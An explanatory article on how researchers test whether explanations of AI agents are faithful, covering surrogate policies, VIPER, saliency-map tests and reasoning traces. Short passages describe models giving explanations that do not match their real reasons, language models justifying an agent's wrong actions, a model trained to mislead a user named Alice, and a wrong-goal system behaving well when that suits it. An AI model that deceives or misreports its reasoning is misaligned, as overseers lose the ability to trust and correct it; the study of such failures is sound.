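# How to measure whether an explanation of an agent's behavior is faithful

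## What does it mean for an explanation of an agent to be faithful?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Game-playing programs, robots and language models that use tools are all agents. Most modern agents run on neural networks, and nobody can tell why a network acted as it did just by reading its millions or billions of numerical settings. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain an agent's behavior with pictures, rules, selected recordings or sentences. An explanation is faithful if it is accurate about what drives the behavior. Several measures are meant to test this, but they often disagree, partly because "what drives the behavior" can mean more than one thing.

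Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, which is a numerical score for the immediate result. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. Researchers write π(a | s) for the probability that an agent following policy π takes action a in state s. The goal of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time (Saulières, 2025, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, written s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on.

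The same terms apply to language model agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid toward a goal square. The model received the grid as text and answered with one move at a time. The researchers estimated its policy by counting how often it made each move from each square.

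### Kinds of explanation

One way to explain an agent is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the agent's choices in a form people can read. Saulières counts 34 works that do this, and half of them use decision trees, which pick an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state. A surrogate can also be a set of formal rules, such as "if the door is locked and there is no key in hand, go to the key." If the agent learned its policy as rules from the start, the rules are the policy itself, so the explanation exactly matches the agent's choices.

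A saliency map marks the parts of an observation that supposedly influenced an action. One common method blurs a small patch of the game screen, measures how much the policy's output changes, and repeats this across the image. The map then highlights the patches whose blurring changed the output most. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes related methods that identify the steps of a trajectory that did most to determine the final reward.

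Other methods show examples of the agent's behavior. HIGHLIGHTS, a program from 2018, uses the agent's estimates of future reward to find states where the choice of action matters a lot. It then makes short clips that show each state and what happened just before and after it. The clips give viewers a summary of the agent's strengths and weaknesses without hours of watching, but viewers have to work out the reasons for its actions themselves.

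Verbal accounts give reasons in words. Some researchers collected explanations that people had written for an agent's actions and trained a second model to write similar ones. Language models can comment on their own behavior or another agent's without such training. They also often write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. *From Features to Actions* (2026) argues that an explanation of an agent that uses tools has to account for the whole sequence of actions and tool calls, not only the final text. Few earlier works explain sequences. Saulières's survey of work up to 2024 includes only 13 that do, compared with 90 that explain single actions and 176 that explain a policy as a whole.

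### Faithful and plausible

A convincing explanation can be false, so *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The paper is about language systems that give single outputs, but the distinction applies unchanged to agents. In its example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that never took place, which could be worse than having no explanation.

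An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights show what the system relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgments of quality at all, because such judgments measure plausibility.

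Verbal explanations are the most exposed to this problem, because a model that learned from human explanations learned to sound like them. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) demonstrates this in a small test. Language models were asked in an ordinary way to explain 20 cases in which an agent had taken a demonstrably wrong action. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024, fluently justified the mistake in 16 cases each, and a Gemini model did so in 19. They presented the error as, for example, caution about costs or following a forecast. Twenty cases are too few to rank the models, but even for the models that did this least often, the low end of the statistical range is above half. The score does not measure whether readers believed the justifications.

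Inconsistent terms cause some of the confusion. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that the same word can refer to different quantities across papers, and that a single quantity can have several names. For example, a property called robustness in one paper may be called stability, or even fidelity, in another. These researchers treat "faithfulness" and "fidelity" as synonyms, but it helps to distinguish them. Faithfulness is the property people want, and fidelity is a score for how well an explanation matches the agent on a stated set of situations, using a stated method of comparison.

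### Actions, causes and goals

An explanation of an agent can be accurate about which actions the agent takes, what causes them, and what goal they serve. A small invented example shows how these differ.

An agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 11 squares and makes five moves, each one square left or right. It earns a reward for reaching a coin, and in training the coin is always at the right end, five squares away. The trained agent always moves right, wherever the coin is. One person explains its behavior as "it goes to the coin", and another as "it goes right".

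Both explanations fit every move of every training run. But "it goes to the coin" is wrong about both the cause and the goal, since the agent would make the same five moves if someone took the coin away. "It goes right" is correct about the actions and correct, though incomplete, about the cause, but it gives almost no information about the goal. The agent may be heading for the right-hand end, or it may only be repeating one move. Five steps right from the middle finish on the last square either way, so no run from that starting point could separate the two. How could any measure tell the true explanation from the false one if all the evidence comes from runs that fit both?

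Real agents show the same split. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language-model agents play Texas Hold'em poker. In one version each agent wrote out its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even, the rule for choosing a move, and its decision. The stated decision almost always matched the move: the two conflicted in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. The decision did not always follow from the reasoning. In one hand Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even point at 16.7%, restated a rule under which it had to raise, and then merely called, because the hand seemed "marginal". Of the 653 Haiku errors that Wang could classify, 218 were of this kind, and all but one leaned toward caution. (For DeepSeek-Reasoner the share was only 8%.)

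Haiku's stated decision thus predicts its move nearly every time, but a reader who took the stated rule for the cause would be misled in those 218 decisions. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut such lapses from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, which suggests that a habit of hedging was part of the real cause. Wang's check only compares the lines of text with one another and with the move, so it catches contradictions but would miss a false account that was consistent. The results also depend heavily on how one reads the text. When a simple program guessed Haiku's decision from free-form reasoning instead of a labeled line, the rate of apparent conflict between decision and move rose from 0.7% to 26.4%, largely because the reasoning mentions several possible moves in passing.

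An explanation can fit most of an agent's actions and still miss something that influences them, as a grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues shows. In one set of grids, they placed a key that opened nothing. "It heads for the goal square" would have been an excellent summary of the agent's behavior, since the agent reached that square in 98.9% of runs and 97.2% of its moves were optimal. Yet it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. A saliency map that marked the key on those moves would have identified the cause correctly, but it could still have misled a viewer about the agent's goal, because an agent trying to open a door also walks toward keys.

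Much of the research on explaining agents has left goals aside. The simplified framework in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) assumes that an agent has a single preset goal, which doesn't need explaining. If users might not know the goal, developers can write it into the explanation. That is reasonable if training worked, but if the agent learned a different goal, the explanation will wrongly give the one its designers intended. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) instead treat the goal as a hypothesis. A user proposes a desire, such as delivering soup, and the method estimates from observed behavior how far the agent is acting on it at each moment. They warn that people who interpret opaque agents without such checks tend to attribute human motives to them and may deceive themselves.

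### Learned wrong goals and deception

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the intended goal the intended objective and the goal the agent pursues the behavioral objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must be capable of reaching the intended goal in the new situation. The definition in that paper doesn't require the agent to represent any goal internally, only to behave in a way that fits one.

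*AI Deception* (2023) defines deception as systematically creating false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. This definition does not require an AI system to literally have beliefs or goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on the narrower case of strategic deception, where the system acts as it does because of the effect on someone else's beliefs, as a bluffing poker player does.

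### Why there is usually no answer key

Researchers can check an explanation's claims about an agent's actions by running the agent and recording what it does, although the record covers only the situations they tried. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that claims about the reasoning behind those actions can't be checked against a correct answer, because people could write that answer only if they already understood the model, and then they wouldn't need an explanation.

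An agent's goals are even harder to explain faithfully. Arghal and colleagues note that no established method exists for attributing goals to agents, and that a system with the wrong goals may behave well when doing so is useful to it. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that no general method can recover, after training, the outcome a traditional reinforcement learning agent intended. Such an agent typically stores one estimate of total future reward for each action, and very different futures can add up to the same total, so developers have to collect the missing information during training.

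Researchers disagree even about which examples count as deception. Smith and colleagues consider a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice. The model misleads Alice, but it may do so automatically, without regard to what she believes. To decide whether this is deception, a researcher must make claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can label with confidence.

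Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created test cases where the true explanation is known, at least for single answers. They edited facts stored in language models so that, for example, two versions of a model would both deny that Paris is the capital of France, one because it now had Berlin as the capital and the other because it had London. Each version's explanation is false for the other, so a sound measure should score the true one higher. The seven measures they tested, on two small models from 2024, often did no better than chance. This is a serious warning about the measures, but it depends on the edits having worked as planned, and it may not hold to the same degree for agents that take many steps.

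*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit explanations that a model gives of its own behavior. One reason is that a language model may respond differently each time it runs, so one run provides little evidence.

Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find some input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task, and over which range of inputs, instead of judging it simply "faithful" or "unfaithful".

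## How closely does a simpler copy of the agent act like the agent?

A surrogate gives an action for every situation, so researchers can check it by comparing its actions with the agent's. The usual score is action agreement, the expected share of situations in which the two choose the same action. If π is the agent's policy, σ is the surrogate's, and d is a distribution of situations, then

agreement = P(σ(s) = π(s)), where s comes from d.

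Researchers record some situations, compare the agent's action in each with that of the simpler copy, or surrogate, and count the matches. When the agent sets a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, the two actions rarely match exactly, so researchers measure how far apart they are instead. A surrogate for such an agent can be a list of rules that each pair a condition with a linear formula for the action, as in *ORCAID* (2026).

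The score depends heavily on d, the distribution of situations in which the surrogate and the agent are compared. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, points out that these situations can come from the agent's own runs, from runs in which the surrogate is in control, or from a set hand-picked for a particular question. Suppose an agent drives well and spends nearly all its time in the middle of the lane. A surrogate might agree with it in 99% of those situations. But if the surrogate drives, one slightly wrong turn can bring the car to the edge of the road, where the surrogate had no examples to learn from, and agreement there might be only 50%.

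It also helps to know how well a trivial surrogate would do. If an agent goes straight 95% of the time, the single rule "go straight" gets 95% agreement. *ReShap* (2026) reports agreement for three kinds of surrogate across several games and training algorithms, but for one algorithm, the recorded runs of Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner contained only one distinct action per game, so a surrogate that always chose that action would have scored 100%.

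### How small disagreements add up

Agreement is measured per step, and agents take many steps. If a surrogate agrees with the agent on 99% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance that it agrees on all of 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.9% agreement, the chance is about 82%.

Errors usually aren't independent, because a wrong action changes the situations that follow. This is called compounding error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a model predicts each output in a sequence from the one before. The model errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous output, but when it relies on its own previous output, a mistake carries over into the next prediction. The formula for this problem gives an average of about 76 mistakes in 200 steps, compared with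 2 if the errors were independent.

Ross and colleagues also compare what different training methods can guarantee. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of following policy π for T steps. Plain imitation trains the surrogate only on situations from the agent's own runs. If the surrogate disagrees with the agent in a share ε of those situations, then

J(σ) ≤ J(π) + T²ε.

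The surrogate has T chances to make its first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. The bound is tight because in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T. With 200 steps and 99% agreement, the bound on the extra cost is 400, but a run can't cost more than 200 in total. So 99% agreement in the situations the agent itself encounters doesn't guarantee anything about how the surrogate would perform.

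Their alternative is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It begins with plain imitation, then puts the surrogate in control and records where it goes. The agent supplies the action it would have taken in each of those situations, and the surrogate trains again on everything collected so far. After enough rounds, one of the surrogates satisfies

J(σ) ≤ J(π) + uTε + O(1),

where O(1) is a constant that doesn't grow with T. Here ε is the lowest disagreement that any one candidate surrogate could have achieved across the situations collected during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the agent takes over again right afterward. If the agent can recover within a few steps, u is small. With u = 2, the extra cost in the example above falls from 400 to 4, plus the constant. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u is about as large as T, and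 DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain imitation.

Later theory is more favorable to plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyzes a version that maximizes the probability of the expert's recorded actions instead of counting mismatches. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the paper bounds the difference between the expert's runs and the imitator's by 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ is the accepted chance of failure and n is the number of recorded runs. The length of a run doesn't appear in the bound. However, the bound approaches zero as n grows, which is possible only if one of the candidates behaves exactly like the expert. A tree small enough to read usually can't copy a neural network exactly, so this result is less reassuring for explanations than for imitation in general.

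### VIPER

DAgger with ordinary agreement treats all disagreements alike, even though some cost far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which uses the network's own estimates to tell them apart. The estimate Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy as usual. V(s) is the same quantity for the action the agent would actually choose. VIPER works as follows:

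1. Let the network play several games, and record each situation with the action the network chose.
2. Give each situation s the weight V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), which is how much reward the worst available action would lose.
3. Draw a new training set from the record, picking situations in proportion to their weights.
4. Fit a decision tree to that set.
5. Let the tree play several games, label the situations it meets with the network's choices, add them to the record, and return to step 2.
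6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

In Pong, when the ball is far away, any movement of the paddle leads to about the same score, so the weight is close to zero. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, a wrong move loses the point, so the weight is large. VIPER therefore uses the tree's limited number of branches on the moments that decide points, and puts little weight on copying the network when its choice barely affects the score. DAgger's guarantee requires a kind of mathematical smoothness that decision trees lack, so VIPER uses DAgger's procedure as a heuristic.

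In 2018, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect Pong score of 21, using seven numbers describing the ball and paddle as input. A DAgger tree needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. On a simulated running robot, a tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it took 9,757 nodes, far too many for anyone to read as an explanation. Saulières reports that a later method, MoËT, beat VIPER on both fidelity and reward by combining several trees, each weighted by a function.

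Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) raised a different objection in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*. When VIPER's tree is in control, it collects situations that the network might never encounter, and these still shape the final tree. Their own method, Dpic, learns only from the network's runs but takes into account how much reward each possible action would gain or lose. On Pong, Dpic performed about as well as VIPER, and the situations it visited were much closer to the network's, with a mismatch of 0.087 compared with 0.345 for VIPER. A version of VIPER trained without the tree's own games scored −7.6 instead of 21, although Li and colleagues reported that its fidelity was equivalent.

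### Surrogates that aim for fidelity

VIPER optimizes for reward, so its trees can play well while acting differently from the network. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and Tan, 2023) introduces a method called FIPE to correct this. FIPE subtracts a penalty from the reward based on the squared difference between the probabilities that the network and the surrogate give to an action. A coefficient sets the penalty's weight. After each round of training, FIPE keeps the new surrogate only if it scores higher than the old one on this combined measure.

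They tested it on small battles in the video game StarCraft II, measuring agreement on the network's own situations. In a battle with three marines, the FIPE tree reached 89.3% agreement, compared with 71.7% for DAgger and 66.0% for VIPER. With eight marines, the results were stranger:

| Surrogate | Agreement with the network | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER tree | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| DAgger tree | 76.7% | 22.8% |
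| FIPE support vector machine | 76.9% | 78.8% |
| FIPE nearest-neighbor model | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE tree | 79.1% | 24.0% |

All five agreement scores fall within three percentage points of each other, but the share of battles won ranges from almost none to nearly four fifths. Each surrogate disagrees with the network on more than a fifth of its actions, and which actions they disagree on evidently matters far more than how many. The tree with the highest agreement won less than a third as many battles as the support vector machine, which separates situations with mathematical boundaries and is harder to read than a tree.

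A policy graph simplifies the situations an agent faces instead of the rule it follows. Researchers describe each situation with a few true-or-false statements, such as "the pole is falling to the left". They then count how often the agent takes each action in each simplified situation and record what happens next. In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021) trained 105 agents to balance a pole on a cart and built a graph for each one. To test each graph, they used it to control the cart, choosing the action the agent had taken most often in the current simplified situation.

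With 10 statements, the graphs often dropped the pole. The agents had learned to hold the pole at a steady tilt by keeping the cart moving, and none of the 10 statements could describe that. Adding two more statements solved the problem. Someone who only read the explanations might never have noticed the gap, since they could sound sensible even with those two statements missing.

The improved graphs succeeded in 78.16% of runs, and the agents in 78.65%. But the graphs often balanced the pole with different movements: when both faced the same random scenarios, the correlation between their average cart movements was only 0.26. Climent and colleagues also tried choosing at random, at every step, between the agent's action and the graph's. This mixture succeeded in 72.95% of runs, compared with only 5.54% when the agent's actions were mixed with random ones. So the graph's actions were largely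 compatible with the agent's strategy, even though they were not always the same as the agent's.

Other surrogates cover only what might happen next. In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) build local trees by starting many simulations from the current situation and grouping the results by the action the network would take next. They merge rare groups into common ones to keep the tree narrow, then repeat the process for later steps. The branches show the agent's possible plans and how likely each one is. In a simulation where the agent chose the order in which cities started vaccination programs, the trees scored 1.6% worse than the network, while LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear formula around one situation, scored 23.0% worse.

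That comparison makes the trees look somewhat better than they are, because at each step the tree only limited the options and the network picked the one it rated highest. The small loss suggests that the tree left out few important actions, but it doesn't show that a person could predict the network's choices from the tree. The approach works better in predictable environments. In a grid world where every move succeeded, the trees matched the network's score exactly. When the agent took a random action 10% of the time, they scored 4.4% lower than the network.

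### Comparing rewards and predicted values

The vaccine result is a reward gap, |J(σ) − J(π)|, the difference between the surrogate's total reward (or cost) and the agent's. It is easy to measure and reflects compounding error, since the surrogate's mistakes affect the situations it faces later. But Bewley notes that very different policies can earn the same total, so a gap of zero does not show that the surrogate acts like the agent.

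Some explanations predict the consequences of an action instead of the action itself. Researchers score these by the error in predicted value. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, explain agents that manage internet traffic or choose the quality of streaming video. For video, CrystalBox splits the expected future reward into picture quality, changes in quality, and stalling. Its fidelity error for each part c is

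‖Q_c − predicted Q_c‖,

the distance between the true future reward from that part and the prediction.

In one example, a streaming agent chose medium quality at one moment and high quality at another, although the two moments looked nearly identical. LIME listed the same important inputs for both choices, so it didn't explain why they differed. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would cause stalling in one case but not in the other. On network recordings it hadn't trained on, CrystalBox's predictions were more accurate than estimates from simulated futures, both for actions the agent took and for those it didn't.

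Even a perfect forecast of this kind describes what happens after an action, which may not be why the network chose it. A network could avoid stalling by following a crude rule about download times, without computing anything like an expected stalling penalty.

The same explanation method can also have lower action agreement for one agent than for another, yet a smaller value error. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) summarize an agent as a graph and attach two predictions to each group of situations, one for future task reward and one for future risk of breaking a safety rule. They report each value error as a percentage of the scale of the values. In a navigation task, the graph for an ordinary agent matched 63.4% of its actions, with errors of 30.4% for reward and 44.5% for risk. For an agent trained to handle the task and safety together, the graph matched only 32.4% of actions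 and the risk error was higher, at 62.8%, but the reward error was lower, at 25.6%. The paper's introduction gives the risk error as below 33.5%, but this is true for only one of the five agents in this task.

### When the better copy gets the lower score

A made-up example shows how completely the rankings can reverse. An agent walks 50 steps down a two-lane corridor, picking the left or right lane at each step. The choice matters only at step 30, where the left lane leads to the exit and the right lane leads to a pit. The agent always goes left there and earns a reward of 1.

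Surrogate A makes the same choice as the agent at every step except step 30. Surrogate B goes left at step 30, as the agent does, but picks a different lane from the agent at 10 of the harmless steps.

| Measure | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the agent's steps | 98% | 80% |
| Total reward (agent: 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Agreement weighted by the cost of a wrong action | 0% | 100% |

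Taking the situations from the surrogate's own runs wouldn't expose A's problem, because A's run ends in the pit at step 30 and it agrees with the agent on 29 of those 30 steps, or 97%. Weighting each step by how much the agent could lose by acting wrongly there, as VIPER does, would expose it. B is better for explaining why the agent survives, but A is more useful to someone who shares the corridor with the agent and needs to know which lane it will be in.

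Bastani and colleagues proved that the reversal can be even more extreme. In their example, an agent moves left along a chain of states and turns down at one of them to collect a reward of T. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the agent only at the turn but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but collects a different reward, less than one point smaller than T.

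Even outside constructed examples, a copy that predicts nearly all of an agent's actions can perform worse than a smaller copy. Bewley describes decision trees that imitated car-driving policies. The largest trees predicted more than 99.9% of actions correctly on new data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

### Same actions, different reasons

None of these scores measures whether the surrogate acts for the same reasons as the agent, so a surrogate can fit every recorded run and still fail on new data. In the coin example, a surrogate with the false rule "move toward the coin" would get perfect scores for agreement, reward and predicted value on the training runs, even if it chose the actions itself. Only moving the coin would show that the rule is false, which is why some tests alter the agent's inputs.

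A surrogate's rules may not be in terms that people understand. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2025) extracted a decision tree from an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man. One path checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, then checks feature 4, then feature 2, and ends at action 7. The features are 16 numbers that a neural network produces by compressing the screen, so a reader can follow the path by hand without being able to tell whether the agent is running from a ghost.

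For some purposes, though, the agent's reasons don't matter. Bewley distinguishes between building a readable agent and interpreting an unreadable one. If a tree will replace the network, the tree's rules are the real reasons for its actions, and nobody needs to know why the network acted as it did. It is then good if the tree outperforms the network. But better performance is a problem if the tree is supposed to explain a network that stays in use, because the tree may hide the network's weaknesses.

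A copy meant to replace the agent must also be tested while it controls the system. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a decision tree trained to replace a network that balances a pole. On the same recorded situations, the tree's forces closely tracked the network's. But the tree could apply only a few fixed levels of force, and it switched rapidly between them where the network had pushed smoothly.

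Bastani and colleagues built their trees as replacements that they could verify mathematically. For a simplified version of Pong, they extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test games. Using a program that checks logical formulas, they still found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball if it started near the edge of the screen. They added one rule to the tree and then proved, in under five seconds, that it could never lose. The original network didn't have this flaw, although they couldn't rule out others. Anyone using the first tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed this flaw to the network.

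## Does the agent depend on what the explanation calls important?

A surrogate can copy an agent's actions for the wrong reasons, so researchers also test explanations by interfering with the agent. If an explanation marks part of an observation as important, they hide or change that part and watch what the agent does. If it marks a moment in a run, they replace the agent's action at that moment. In their survey, Cheng and colleagues give the general rule that damaging whatever the explanation marks as important should hurt the agent's performance a lot, while damaging the rest should hurt it little.

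### Altering the features of an observation

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, compared methods that rate how much each feature of an observation matters to the agent's action. They used four fidelity scores:

| Score | What the researchers change | What they measure | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (accuracy, important features masked) | Set the highest-rated features to zero | How often the action stays the same | Lower |
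| AUM (accuracy, unimportant features masked) | Set the lowest-rated features to zero | How often the action stays the same | Higher |
| PGI (prediction gap, important features) | Add slight noise to the highest-rated features | How far the network's output moves | Higher |
| PGU (prediction gap, unimportant features) | Add slight noise to the lowest-rated features | How far the network's output moves | Lower |

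For an observation x and a network f, PGI is the expected value of |f(x) − f(x′)|, where x′ is a copy of x with noise on only the k highest-rated features. The researchers repeat each test for different values of k and take the area under the resulting curve, so they don't have to decide how many features count as important. (AIM and AUM are close relatives of two scores from language research, comprehensiveness and sufficiency.)

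They tested seven methods on four games in which the agent observes a list of numbers. One was their own, TabularSHAP, which trains a group of decision trees to imitate the agent and then divides the credit for each of the trees' predictions among the features. TabularSHAP had the best result in seven of the eight comparisons on AIM and AUM. In the eight comparisons on PGI and PGU, it had the best result in only one, while TabularLIME, a version of LIME for lists of numbers, had the best result in four.

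The two methods trade places completely on the pole-balancing task, where the agent observes only four numbers:

| Method | AIM (lower is better) | AUM (higher is better) | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

By the masking scores, TabularSHAP identified the features the agent depends on, while TabularLIME's ranking was no better than random. Masking the features TabularLIME ranked "important" changed slightly fewer of the agent's actions than masking the "unimportant" ones. The noise scores lead to the opposite conclusion.

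Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's weaker results to the uncertainty that noise introduces. But the scores also measure different things. AIM and AUM count changes in the agent's action, which TabularSHAP's trees learned to predict, while PGI and PGU measure shifts in the network's output, which can be large without changing the action. Here too, zero is a meaningful value. Setting the pole's angle to zero gives the agent the false information that the pole is upright, rather than removing information about the angle.

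The masking scores were hard to interpret in other games too. In Flappy Bird, the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps, and six of the seven methods had a higher AIM than AUM, the reverse of what a good explanation should produce. In a version of Pong where the agent sees the screen, AIM ranged from 0.11 to 0.15 and AUM from 0.15 to 0.17. Hiding the pixels rated unimportant disrupted the agent almost as much as hiding those rated important, so the agent may have been reacting to the masking itself.

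### Uncovering the screen piece by piece

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) tested five ways of making saliency maps on agents that play four Atari games. As a sanity check, they first replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backward, and made a new map each time. If the map hardly changes, it can't reflect what the network learned.

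Most methods passed. The exception was the popular method of blurring small patches of the screen. Its maps depended little on the output layer, even though that layer influences the action most directly. The method adds up the changes in the network's output for all actions. When Huber and colleagues counted only the change for the chosen action, the maps depended far more on what the output layer had learned.

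Passing this check doesn't show that a map is right, so they also used an insertion test:

1. Cover the whole screen with black or with random noise.
2. Uncover 84 pixels, about 1.2% of the screen, starting with those the map rates highest.
3. Record the network's output for the action it chose on the original screen.
4. Repeat until the whole screen is visible, and compute the area under the curve.

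If the map marks the right pixels, the output should rise early and the area should be large. They ran the test on 1,000 situations per game and included random maps for comparison. These are the average scores in Pac-Man for a method that covers small patches of the screen and records how the output changes:

| Map | Test screen starts black | Test screen starts as noise |
|---|---|---|
| Made with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
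| Made with gray patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each kind of map did well on one version of the test and worse than a random map on the other. The scores also varied widely across situations. According to the 2021 preprint of the study, such maps show only how sensitive the agent is to a particular kind of alteration.

The results also depend on which output is measured. These agents estimate Q(s, a), the future reward after each action, which combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. To isolate the action, the researchers subtracted the average Q across all actions. SARFA, a method that looks for changes specific to the chosen action, generally did best on this adjusted output when the test screen started black, while the patch method often did better on the original Q. The displayed game score, for example, reflects how well the game is going but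 may have little to do with whether to turn left, and none of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at marked it as relevant.

### When the altered input is strange

The main objection to all these tests is that an agent trained on normal screens has never seen one covered in black squares or noise. Its reaction may reflect the strangeness of the screen instead of the importance of what is hidden. Some results support this. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave a completely covered screen a higher value than the real one.

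One response is to retrain the model after removing features, so that unfamiliar inputs should no longer explain a drop in performance. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, describes an earlier benchmark that did this for image classifiers. Researchers removed the features that saliency maps rated highest and trained new models on the altered images. Several saliency methods did little better than random rankings. Later work found that filling the gaps with a fixed value can still distort the results, so researchers used replacements that resemble the rest of the data.

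However, retraining tests a different model. Suppose a driving agent brakes when it sees the brake lights of the car ahead. If researchers hide brake lights during training, a new agent can learn to brake when the gap shrinks, and it may drive just as well. The researchers could then wrongly conclude that brake lights didn't matter to the original agent. Retraining an agent can also be expensive. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *RICE* that the StarCraft agent AlphaStar trained for more than a month, and that retraining an agent of that level can cost millions of dollars.

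Another option is to generate a new screen that still looks like part of the game. Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator to make small changes to a screen that should lead the agent to take a different, specified action. The agent took that action in 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 17% to 28% for an earlier method. When the change works, it is direct evidence that something in it affected the agent. But the generator often failed, so its screens also need to be checked against the agent.

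Researchers can also build a small environment where they know which features should matter. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this with a grid containing a monster and a treasure. The ideal explanation has one mask that hides the monster's coordinates and another that hides the treasure's. A score below 1 means the learned masks are close to this ideal. One version of the method averaged 0.507 and the other 1.913. The test doesn't require showing the agent strange screens, but the ideal explanation is based on the design of the environment, and a real agent may have learned to rely on something else.

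### Changing the game instead of the picture

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) avoided damaged screens by editing the game itself. They used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers move objects and change the display rules. The game then draws a complete, normal-looking screen.

Atrey and colleagues first surveyed how other researchers had used saliency maps. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that were based on the maps. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues therefore proposed that each claim should name what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned from it, and what behavior results. They tested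 three claims in this form.

The best-known example comes from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break a wall of bricks. Saliency maps often light up around a tunnel through the wall, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. To test this, the researchers shifted the whole brick pattern sideways. If the claim was right, the bright area should have followed the tunnel with about the same intensity. Instead, its intensity depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, fading when the tunnel moved left and growing when the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original saliency.

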